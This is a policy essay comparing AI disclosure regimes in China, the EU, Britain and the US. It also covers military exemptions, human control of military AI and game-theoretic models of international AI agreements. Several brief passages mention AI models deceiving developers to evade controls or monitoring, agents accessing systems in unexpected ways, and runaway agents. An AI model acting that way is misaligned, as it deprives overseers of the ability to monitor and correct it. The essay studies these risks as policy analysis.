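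The Californian law covers two things that a register of public services misses. Developers must send the emergency office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law's definition of an incident also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer can report such deception only if its monitoring is good enough to detect it. The law does not set a standard for how well a developer should understand its model's plans.

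New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement for the same companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord originally contained few specifics, but on 3 December officials met the companies and set dates. Each firm agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. A committee of each firm's board would aim to review compliance by the same date (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of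 AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

The controls are meant to stop models from accessing digital systems "in unexpected ways", plainly a response to the summer's incidents. To do that, a company has to watch what its agents do, and reading their plans would help. Under the accord, though, the company chooses the auditor and its own board reviews the results. The government may learn little beyond what the company chooses to share, and it cannot legally penalise a missed deadline. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

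### Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Russia

Other governments, including authoritarian ones, have adopted similar duties. Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, suppliers classify their own systems as low, medium or high risk and must notify the science ministry before a medium- or high-risk system goes into use. High-risk systems must also be assessed for compliance with the law. Vietnam is a one-party state like China, but its law covers risks to health, safety and rights as well as to national security.

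Kazakhstan's AI law took effect in January 2026. It sorts systems by risk, includes transparency and explainability among its principles, and requires labels on AI-generated material. Russia has had rules on recommendation algorithms since October 2023. Websites must tell users that they recommend content and publish an explanation of how they do it. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, can order a site to stop making recommendations and can block it if it refuses.

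These laws suggest that governments of many kinds want to know which AI systems are in use and who is responsible for them. But legislators borrow from one another, so the evidence is weaker than the number of countries would suggest. Vietnam's and Kazakhstan's risk categories resemble the EU's, so their laws may partly reflect the convenience of an existing model. A government may also pass a familiar-looking law to attract foreign investors, regardless of how much it wants to know about the systems.

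None of the three laws requires a company to show that anyone understands how a model reasons. Russia's law requires companies to explain their recommendations publicly, but the explanation can be as general as the one Douyin gives in China.

### Are registers just paperwork?

Critics of algorithm registers call them "transparency theater", meaning that they appear open without helping anyone understand or challenge a system. Much of the criticism comes from the Netherlands, where Amsterdam was one of the first cities to publish a register. The philosopher Luciano Floridi praised the registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki in 2020. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2022) that listing a few systems made AI look like an ordinary public service and drew attention away from the harm governments were doing with it, especially in welfare.

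There was good reason to worry about the use of AI in welfare. The Dutch tax authority used a model to select childcare benefit claims for extra checks, and wrongly pursued thousands of parents for fraud. The country's data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. A register entry describing the system as "a risk model for benefit claims", though accurate, would have been little use to the parents, who needed to know that nationality was one of the inputs and how much it counted.

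The Netherlands now also has a national register, which Pi and colleagues describe as voluntary. A December 2025 review of the register by the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit is subtitled *From Pinnacle of Transparency to Puzzle of Paperwork*.

Mandatory disclosure does not always work if organisations can decide for themselves whether the rule applies to them. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The researchers could not tell whether the others had broken the law or had decided that it did not cover their software.

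Pi and colleagues partly answer the critics. Even if a single record is vague, hundreds together can show which organisations use AI, for what purposes and in which regions. The British records show that several police forces have developed tools to assess risk. Amnesty International used the register in its 2025 investigation of police algorithms, which also found that the domestic-abuse tool was on hold. The tool's record was out of date, but it gave outsiders a specific tool to ask about.

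This reply is strongest for registers that are nearly complete. If departments promptly publish records of harmless chatbots but delay those of controversial tools, the overall pattern will mislead people, and adding more chatbots will not correct it. Companies that stay out of China's register risk losing access to app stores, so it may give a better picture of the country's consumer AI industry than the British register gives of British government, even though each public entry contains much less.

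An overview helps a ministry plan or a researcher decide where to look. It is less useful to a parent who has lost her childcare benefit, because she needs an explanation of that one decision, which other records cannot provide.

The table compares the main systems with China's filing. The entry for high-risk systems describes the rules as they will apply after the postponement.

| System | Who must disclose | To whom | What is checked | What happens on failure |
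|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: algorithm and large-model filings | Companies with public services | The CAC; the public gets a summary | Documents; for generative models, also answers to test questions | No launch, removal, sometimes fines |
| Britain: ATRS | Central government bodies | The public | No outside check | No formal penalty |
| EU: Digital Services Act | The largest platforms and search engines | The Commission, auditors, approved researchers; partly the public | Yearly independent audit; algorithms on request | Fines of up to 6% of turnover |
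| EU: high-risk AI systems | Suppliers, and public authorities that use the systems | An EU database, mostly public | Usually the supplier's own assessment | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU: general-purpose models | Model developers | The AI Office on request; the public gets a training-data summary | Developers' documents and tests; the AI Office can run its own | Corrections, removal from the market, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
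| US: federal inventories | Civilian federal agencies | The public | Agencies' own reviews of high-impact uses | The agency must stop the use or obtain a waiver |
| US: rules on ideological bias | Companies selling language models to federal agencies | The agency buying the model | Documents and evidence of neutrality | Loss of the contract |
| California: frontier-developer law | Large developers of advanced models | The public and the state emergency office | No routine outside test | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
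| US: White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Their own boards and auditors | Internal controls | No legal penalty |

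## Military and intelligence exemptions, and whether armed forces want AI they can understand

Most civilian disclosure rules exempt armed forces and intelligence services in some way. For example, if a Dutch hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first, that software will have to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems once the postponed parts of the Act apply. The Act would not cover the same software if the Dutch army used it on wounded soldiers in a field hospital.

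### What the laws leave out

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, regardless of who carries out the work. A system that a private contractor uses only to analyse drone footage for an army is therefore excluded too. The article also preserves member states' powers over national security.

Police forces and border agencies are only partly exempt. They must register their high-risk systems, but in a restricted section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Under Article 49(4), these entries omit the short description of inputs and operating logic that suppliers of other high-risk systems must provide. An official could learn from an entry that a border agency has software for assessing asylum claims, but would have to use other powers to find out how it works.

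The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but these activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Someone who suspects that an intelligence service's software has flagged her may therefore gain no rights from the convention beyond those she already has.

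In the United States, the 2020 order that established the federal AI inventories excludes AI used "in whole or in part" in defence or national-security systems. In October 2024, however, the Biden administration told national-security agencies to compile annual inventories of their own high-impact uses of AI.

China's generative AI measures cover only services offered to the public, so they need no exemption for military software such as a program that helps the People's Liberation Army (PLA) plan an exercise. China's data security law also leaves the rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The commission has not published a register of military algorithms, if it keeps one, and the filing rules of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) give it no way to see the PLA's software.

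### Models with civilian and military users

The company that supplies both hospitals still has to comply with the AI Act because of its civilian customer. According to the Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, the Act also applies when a civilian hospital borrows software developed only for the army, even temporarily.

The army may benefit from the civilian rules, since it gets a product with documentation and test results. But those results come from civilian patients. A system that ranks victims of traffic accidents well might do badly with blast injuries, or when half its sensors have frozen. The army would have to run its own tests, which the Act does not require.

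General-purpose models make this a common problem. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which also sell models to the public. In October, Reuters reported that the Chinese state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. The CAC's tests of DeepSeek's public chatbot would have covered its answers on subjects such as Chinese history, not its ability to help drive a vehicle under fire. If the army then trained the model further on classified data, the filing would no longer describe the model the army used. Filings already miss internal and unreleased civilian models, but for military versions the barrier is legal as well as practical.

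Where the law exempts an army, the supplier's contract may contain the only outside limits on how the army uses a model. Such limits led to a dispute in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The company argued, among other things, that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. It declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A private company is an odd choice to set limits on an army, but the developer knows more than its customer about where the model fails.

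### What the American armed forces have asked for

The Pentagon's policies suggest that it cares how a weapon works as well as whether it hits the target. In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles for AI, including that systems should be "traceable". This means that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and of how it was developed and operates, and that others should be able to audit its data sources and methods. A separate principle, "governable", covers the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The Pentagon therefore treated understanding and human control as different requirements, though the wording lets it decide which personnel are "relevant" and how much understanding is "appropriate".

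The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is best known for requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 version also called for controls that trained operators could readily understand, and for technology and data sources that relevant personnel could audit and explain. It required senior officials to approve many new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot, despite a common belief that it did.

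DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also funded a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. One of its motivating examples was an intelligence analyst who receives a recommendation from an algorithm and has to decide whether to pass it on. She is answerable for the report, and American intelligence standards require her to describe the quality of her sources and the uncertainty in her judgments, so citing the algorithm's recommendation would not be enough.

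DARPA's research teams developed explanations, such as maps of the parts of an image that most influenced a classification, and tested them on people. David Gunning, who had managed the programme, and his colleagues reviewed the results in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (2021). Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But the explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. The explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases.

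That last result is encouraging, because an analyst most needs an explanation when she is about to pass on a mistake. The programme did not show that the explanations would work in combat. Most participants in the user studies were not soldiers, and a person reviewing images at a desk has time to read an explanation. Users can also find an explanation helpful even when it misdescribes what the model did.

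More recent American policy has put speed first. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for his department, which now calls itself the Department of War. In it he told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. By contrast, two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June aim to preserve human judgment, accountability and skills as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress had passed neither by late November.

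The American record is therefore good evidence that military planners see the value of understanding AI, but much weaker evidence that they will delay a useful weapon until they understand it.

### What Chinese defence writers worry about

Chinese military experts have published similar worries. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. Many of the experts doubted that the PLA was ready to use AI as widely as its leaders hoped. They described problems with data, sensors, communications, testing and cybersecurity. They also worried that people could not follow AI systems' reasoning or rely on their behaviour, and some warned that an error could escalate a conflict.

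There are reasons to be cautious about this evidence. Journal articles do not bind the PLA, which may disregard their advice when it buys equipment, and researchers who want funding for trustworthy AI have an incentive to describe existing AI as untrustworthy. But Chinese writers gain little politically by telling the world that their army has weaknesses, so the number who did so is fairly persuasive. Their concerns were also mostly practical, about whether the systems would work in a war.

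The Chinese Communist Party has another reason to care because it insists on absolute control of the army. PLA writings have long complained of the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. A leader who shares this low opinion of his officers may want AI to do more of their work, but it is hard to tell from published sources whether he would want it to explain its decisions or would be satisfied if it followed orders.

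### Speed, secrecy and an enemy who adapts

Some military decisions leave no time for an explanation. If a ship's radar detects an incoming missile 30 kilometres away, travelling at one kilometre per second, the crew has 30 seconds to respond. An officer who spent ten seconds reading why the computer had classified the object as a missile would use a third of that time. Navies therefore let some defensive weapons fire automatically, and Directive 3000.09 did not require the extra senior review for systems that defend crewed ships and bases against such attacks.

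The crew can still understand the system beforehand by learning what it mistakes for a missile and in which conditions they should turn off the automatic mode. For very fast weapons, this matters more than an on-screen explanation during the attack.

AI also reduces the number of staff needed, which makes close review less likely. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco, also of CSET, described how an American army corps used Maven, a system that combines data from many sources to help find targets. Users estimated that about 20 people could match a targeting operation that had needed some 2,000 during the Iraq war. Even if much of the reduction came from better databases and displays, 20 people cannot examine each target as thoroughly as 2,000 could.

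The PLA faces the same temptation. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said the PLA has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Liao warned that without clear rules on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He expects repeated fatal mistakes before a catastrophe forces governments to reconsider. He also noted a lack of concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or prolong a war, so the likelihood of such a catastrophe is hard to judge.

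Secrecy makes faults in AI models harder to find. Millions of people use public chatbots, and some of them publish the mistakes they find. Only a small group with security clearances may ever see a classified model, and its designers may be the only ones in that group who could spot a subtle error.

An army, however, has a reason to look inside its models that most civilian users do not, because an enemy may try to fool them. Software that finds missile launchers in satellite photographs could score 98% in tests by recognising the camouflage nets over the launchers instead of the launchers themselves. The tests would not reveal this if every launcher in them had a net. In a war, the enemy could put nets over empty lorries and keep the launchers under plain roofs. Interpretability methods might expose the flaw before a war, whereas behavioural tests would expose it only if someone had thought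 to include cases such as a lorry under a net.

Being able to read an AI system's plan would matter when the system coordinates many movements. Suppose an AI agent in charge of supplies moves fuel, ambulances and bridging equipment towards a tense border because it predicts that winter will close the roads. Each delivery is reasonable, but together they look like preparations for an invasion. A commander who could read the whole plan would probably hold back the bridging equipment, or at least warn the foreign ministry.

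Armed forces have strong reasons to want AI they can understand, particularly for planning, intelligence and weapons that leave them time to think. They are likely to accept less understanding when a system is very fast or greatly reduces the staff needed, or when they believe the enemy already has something similar. Wanting to understand their own systems would not make them show those systems to a rival.

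### What the United States and China have agreed about human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. China had not made such a statement before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the White House's published wording. The White House text also called for prudence in developing military AI. It was unclear at the time whether further talks or action would follow.

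The statement covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon, but not necessarily the information on which that decision is based. If an AI early-warning system wrongly reported an attack and a president ordered retaliation, a human would still have made the decision. The statement does not require that anyone be able to check how the system reached its warning.

The understanding between Xi and Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 appears broader but is much less certain. It is known mainly from an interview that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later said that no major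 military operation should begin without human involvement.

These formulations differ considerably. If a human must take part in every military decision that AI makes, a ship's automatic defences might break the rule each time they fire. If a human must approve only the start of a major operation, a general could approve a campaign and then let software choose its targets for days. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

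Official texts do not settle the question. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The article contains no specific commitment on military AI. The White House had not released its own summary of the meeting when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared, around 20 November. VOA reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

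Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). The guardrails may be part of the wider AI dialogue the two governments agreed to in September, rather than a separate military agreement.

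Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also met in Shenzhen on 19 November, which gave them an obvious opportunity to put a military commitment on AI in writing. In a declaration issued in their names that day, they repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and should not be fought. They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* lists the declaration's four points as UN reform, energy supplies, the immunity of officials and nuclear war, none of which concerns AI.

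Bessent may still have reported the conversation accurately. Leaders often make private agreements that their staff write down later, and Xi's public statements about human control are consistent with Bessent's account. But commanders in either army cannot yet look up what the understanding requires of them.

### Approving an action without understanding it

Even a clear, written rule on human control could leave the human with very little to do. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. Its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they followed the computer. The British inquiry found several causes, including a fault in the Tornado's identification signal. It also criticised the training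 of Patriot crews, who had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

The operators had full authority to hold fire. They lacked the knowledge they needed to doubt the classification, and the time to acquire it.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database that analysts used to cross-check information. If the officer's account is right, one person could approve 180 targets in an hour and still satisfy a rule that a human must be involved.

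Training helps, but a short introductory course could make an operator overconfident. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in pictures, with and without advice. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were more likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public and nobody's life depended on their answers, so trained officers may behave differently.

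The best-known case of a human catching a machine's mistake involved someone who knew the machine's weaknesses. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles, knew that the system was new and not fully proven, and had no confirmation from ground radar. These were enough for him to doubt the warning without knowing what had caused it. The system had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches.

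A useful rule on human control might therefore require that the person have, in addition to a button, a minimum amount of time to decide, a second source of information and a record of the system's known failures.

### Texts that ask for understanding

Diplomats have tried to write some of this into international rules. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 2023 report recommended limits on the types of target such weapons can attack and on the duration, area and scale of their operations, and proper training for operators. The chair's working draft of May 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". These measures mostly restrict what a weapon can do. A drone that can attack only radar stations, within one valley and for one hour, is fairly safe for people elsewhere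 even if nobody understands its software, but people in the valley still depend on its ability to tell a radar station from a mobile-phone mast.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This test is stricter than requiring human control, but it covers only a weapon's effects, not every step of the processing behind them. An army could probably meet it with a simple weapon used in a restricted area, but would have much more trouble with one that learns during use.

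China raised that problem as well. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as ones that can evolve through their own learning in ways that exceed human expectations. It also listed lethality, a complete absence of human control, indiscriminate killing and the impossibility of stopping the weapon once launched. If a weapon must have all these features to be unacceptable, hardly any army would want to build one, and the ban would barely restrict China.

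Political declarations contain the most direct wording on understanding military AI, though none is legally binding. The United States launched one in 2023 that more than 50 countries have endorsed, but China has not. Under it, states should ensure that people who use military AI or approve its use understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to judge when to use it, partly so that they do not trust it too readily. A country's own defence staff should also be able to audit the methods, data and design.

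A separate series of summits began in The Hague in 2023 with a general call for responsible military AI, which both the United States and China supported. The 2024 summit in Seoul produced a more specific text, which states that relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs of military AI, and that work on explainability should continue. About 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

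## When a shared domestic interest can support an international norm

Many governments want to understand the AI that companies sell at home, and armed forces often want to understand their own weapons. But rivals that share these interests may still not agree on a useful rule. A treaty that requires chatbot testing changes nothing if both states would test anyway. And a shared interest in legible military AI may not be enough to make two states act together if neither would slow down its army for it.

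### Harmony and cooperation

Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), a study of how states work together without a dominant power, calls the first of these situations harmony. Each government pursues its own interests without regard for the others, and its policies happen to help the others reach their goals. Cooperation, by contrast, requires governments to adjust what they do to suit one another, usually after negotiating.

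Suppose China and the United States each ban the sale of AI agents that break into hospital networks, because each wants to protect its own hospitals. Some of those agents would also have attacked hospitals abroad, so the two policies are in harmony, and each country makes the other safer without an agreement. The two governments would need to cooperate, however, if they promised to hold back faster battle-planning software until their officers could follow its plans. Each would be giving something up and would want to know that the other had done the same.

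Keohane thought harmony was rare in world politics, even where everyone could gain. Free trade benefits consumers in every country, but governments still protect industries that would lose from foreign competition, which harms other countries. AI testing could create a similar conflict. A ministry might write a sensible safety test but accept results only from a domestic laboratory where foreign companies wait two years for an appointment. Its government and those of the foreign companies would still share an interest in safe AI, but they would need to negotiate over the laboratory requirement.

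### What high compliance can hide

States keep most of the treaties they sign. In the early 1990s several scholars concluded from this that treaties need little enforcement, and that openness, technical help and persuasion work better than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), suspected that states complied because most treaties required only modest changes.

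They compare this to a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts. One district has cut rehearsals by 75%, but its orchestra makes no more mistakes than the other district's. She concludes that rehearsals waste money, without considering that the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

A treaty's depth is the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that required a register of public chatbots would have no depth for China, which already has such a register, so China's perfect compliance would not be evidence of the treaty's effect. The same treaty would be fairly deep for the United States, which has no general federal register of private AI models.

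Deeper treaties are harder to keep because they make cheating more profitable. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two states that each charge 100% tariffs. In their example, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if a violation brings back high tariffs for two periods. Larger cuts need longer punishments, and even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

Depth is difficult to measure, as they acknowledge, because nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty. They suggest using current practice or the recent trend as a baseline, but either could mislead in a field that changes as quickly as AI. A rule that companies must keep their agents' plans readable might look demanding when governments sign it, but customers might have insisted on them within a year without the rule.

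A shallow treaty can still be useful. If a later government lost interest in testing chatbots, the treaty would give other countries grounds to complain and give testers at home an argument for keeping their budget.

### A game with two states

A simple game helps to separate the cases. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the values in it.

Two rival states each decide whether to restrict themselves to AI that their own officials can understand. A state that restricts gets a domestic benefit *b*, such as fewer accidents, but loses *c* in performance, because the AI its officials can understand may be slower or less capable. If it restricts alone, it also loses *d* to its rival, perhaps in export sales or military advantage, and the rival gains the same amount. Each state also gains *e* when the other restricts, for example because fewer runaway agents cross the border.

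In the civilian case, *b* is 3 and *c*, *d* and *e* are each 1. In the military case, *b* is 1, *c* is 2, *d* is 3 and *e* is 2. The benefit is smaller in the military case, and falling behind is much more dangerous.

| What happens | Payoff to a state | Civilian | Military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrict | b − c + e | 3 | 1 |
| It restricts alone | b − c − d | 1 | −4 |
| Only its rival restricts | d + e | 2 | 5 |
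| Neither restricts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the civilian case, if a state's rival restricts, the state gets 3 by restricting too and 2 by abstaining. If the rival abstains, it gets 1 by restricting and 0 by abstaining. It should therefore restrict whatever the rival does. This holds whenever the domestic benefit alone (*b*) is greater than the performance cost and the loss to the rival combined (*c* + *d*). Both states end up with 3 with or without a treaty, which makes this a case of harmony.

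The military case is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival restricts, a state gets 5 by abstaining and 1 by restricting. If its rival abstains, it loses 4 by restricting and gets 0 by abstaining. Both therefore abstain and get 0, although each would get 1 if both restricted. Mutual restriction is better for both whenever *b* + *e* is greater than *c*, but each state still does better by abstaining if *b* is less than *c* + *d*. The dilemma therefore arises when *b* lies between *c* − *e* and *c* + *d*, which in the military case means between 0 and 5.

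Below that range, no agreement is worth having. If the performance loss in the military case rose from 2 to 4, mutual restriction would leave each state with −1. A ship's missile defences may be like this, because a crew that waits for an explanation could lose the ship.

An international norm is most useful where states need one another's restraint but each has a reason to cheat. States would agree to one most easily, however, where it would change their behavior least.

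*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also treats AI rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down alone to make its AI safer becomes less secure. The formula includes no domestic benefit from safer AI, which is like setting *b* to zero and makes a pessimistic result likely. Whether that result is right depends on how much governments value understanding AI for their own purposes. The evidence suggests that many value it a good deal for civilian products.

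### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that a state can restrict civilian AI without restricting its army. Suppose instead that one model serves both hospitals and the army, and the state must restrict both uses or neither. If we add the payoffs from the two cases, mutual restriction is worth 4 to each state, restricting alone is worth −3, and abstaining while the rival restricts is worth 7. Both states now abstain and get nothing, so each loses the 3 points it would have had from restricting civilian AI. Governments therefore have a reason besides secrecy to exempt military uses, since an exemption lets them keep the civilian benefit.

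The two states are also assumed to be equally capable and to know all the payoffs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about superintelligence, drops both assumptions. It defines superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. Each of two states chooses to pause or to race. The result depends on how far ahead one of them is, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of the AI, and how uncertain they are that anyone can build superintelligence.

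They find four possible situations. In "Safe Harmony" both states find it rational to pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Subversion" the leader pauses for safety, but the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake. In "Trust" each state would rather pause if the other does, but will race if it expects the other to race.

The simple game cannot produce a Trust situation, because a state's net gain from restricting is *b* − *c* − *d* whether or not its rival restricts. This makes the game too pessimistic about some military agreements. If a runaway AI would ruin both countries, neither has much reason to race against a rival that has paused, and credible reassurance might be enough to secure an agreement. Reassurance does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state does better by cheating even when it is certain its rival will restrict.

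It is hard to know which situation real governments face. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, but the leaders who decide may think the risk is much lower. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is limited now but growing as fear of losing control spreads.

### Why a filing does not reassure a rival

Each state needs proof that the other has restricted its AI in the military case, but not in the civilian case, where it would restrict its own AI regardless of what the other did. An American general could not get that proof from a company's filing with the CAC, because he cannot read the confidential part. If Chinese officials assured him that they had checked a system, he would have to take their word for it.

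Proof matters because states play the game repeatedly. Suppose they choose again every year and value each year's payoff at 95% of the previous year's, the rate Downs and colleagues use for tariffs. Keeping a military agreement forever is worth 20 points to each state. A state that cheats gets 5 points a year until its rival finds out, after which both abstain and get nothing. Cheating is worth about 18.5 points if discovery takes four years and 22.6 if it takes five. The agreement can survive if each side expects to catch the other within four years, but not if it expects to take five.

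The four-year calculation assumes that a cheat loses its lead on discovery, which might not happen with AI. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it has lasted, the faster a country that secretly breaks it can advance. In his main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch the halted leader if it cheated at the start, but less than six months if it cheated two years later. The other side therefore has less time to react and needs closer monitoring, which costs more. After about 19 months, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes any agreement impossible. These figures come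 from an illustrative scenario, but the mechanism would probably operate in any pause during which chips keep accumulating.

A domestic regulator's methods would also be too weak to verify an international agreement. The CAC deals with companies that want access to the Chinese market, whereas *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes a state that might spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and billions more on deceiving inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that examining public AI products would miss violations in systems that are not public.

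### Transparency that endangers the state that offers it

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so often refuse to let a rival's inspectors in. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but what they see must not help their own side win a war. If one state needs to see more than the other can safely show, they cannot make a deal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring revealed only whether a state was cheating, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

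Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking example. After the Gulf War it obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but American intelligence agencies took its secrecy as a sign that it was still pursuing them. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq resisted because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow him. The inspections never settled whether Iraq was still pursuing the weapons, which contributed to the war of 2003.

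Some weapons are easier to limit because outsiders can count them. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could monitor without inspections, but made no comparable deal on armies or air forces.

The risk a country sees in inspections also depends on its political system. Foreign inspectors learn little that is new in a country where a free press already reports on the economy and the army, and private firms run the inspected sites. They learn much more where the government keeps this information secret and the military runs the sites. China is therefore likely to find inspections more dangerous than the United States does, even if both sign the same agreement.

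Military AI is especially hard to inspect. If a rule required battle-planning software to produce readable plans, the most direct check would be to read some of them, but an army could not safely show its war plans to an adversary. It could let inspectors test the software on invented scenarios instead, but they might still learn how the army would respond to a blockade. If inspectors received a copy of the model, they would have unlimited time to search for camouflage that fools it.

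*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that new tools can make arms control harder if they improve espionage as well as monitoring. Interpretability could have this effect, because a method that let an inspector confirm that a model reasons as its owner claims might also show her how to mislead the model.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies and finds two features that make agreements difficult. The first is that outsiders cannot easily tell military uses from civilian ones, so they need intrusive inspections. The second is that the technology is used throughout the armed forces and the economy, so inspectors who come to check one thing learn about many others. Technologies with both features, such as cyber weapons and modern space systems, fall into a "dead zone" where agreements almost never emerged.

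The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but inspecting it reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw inspections as a useful way to show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

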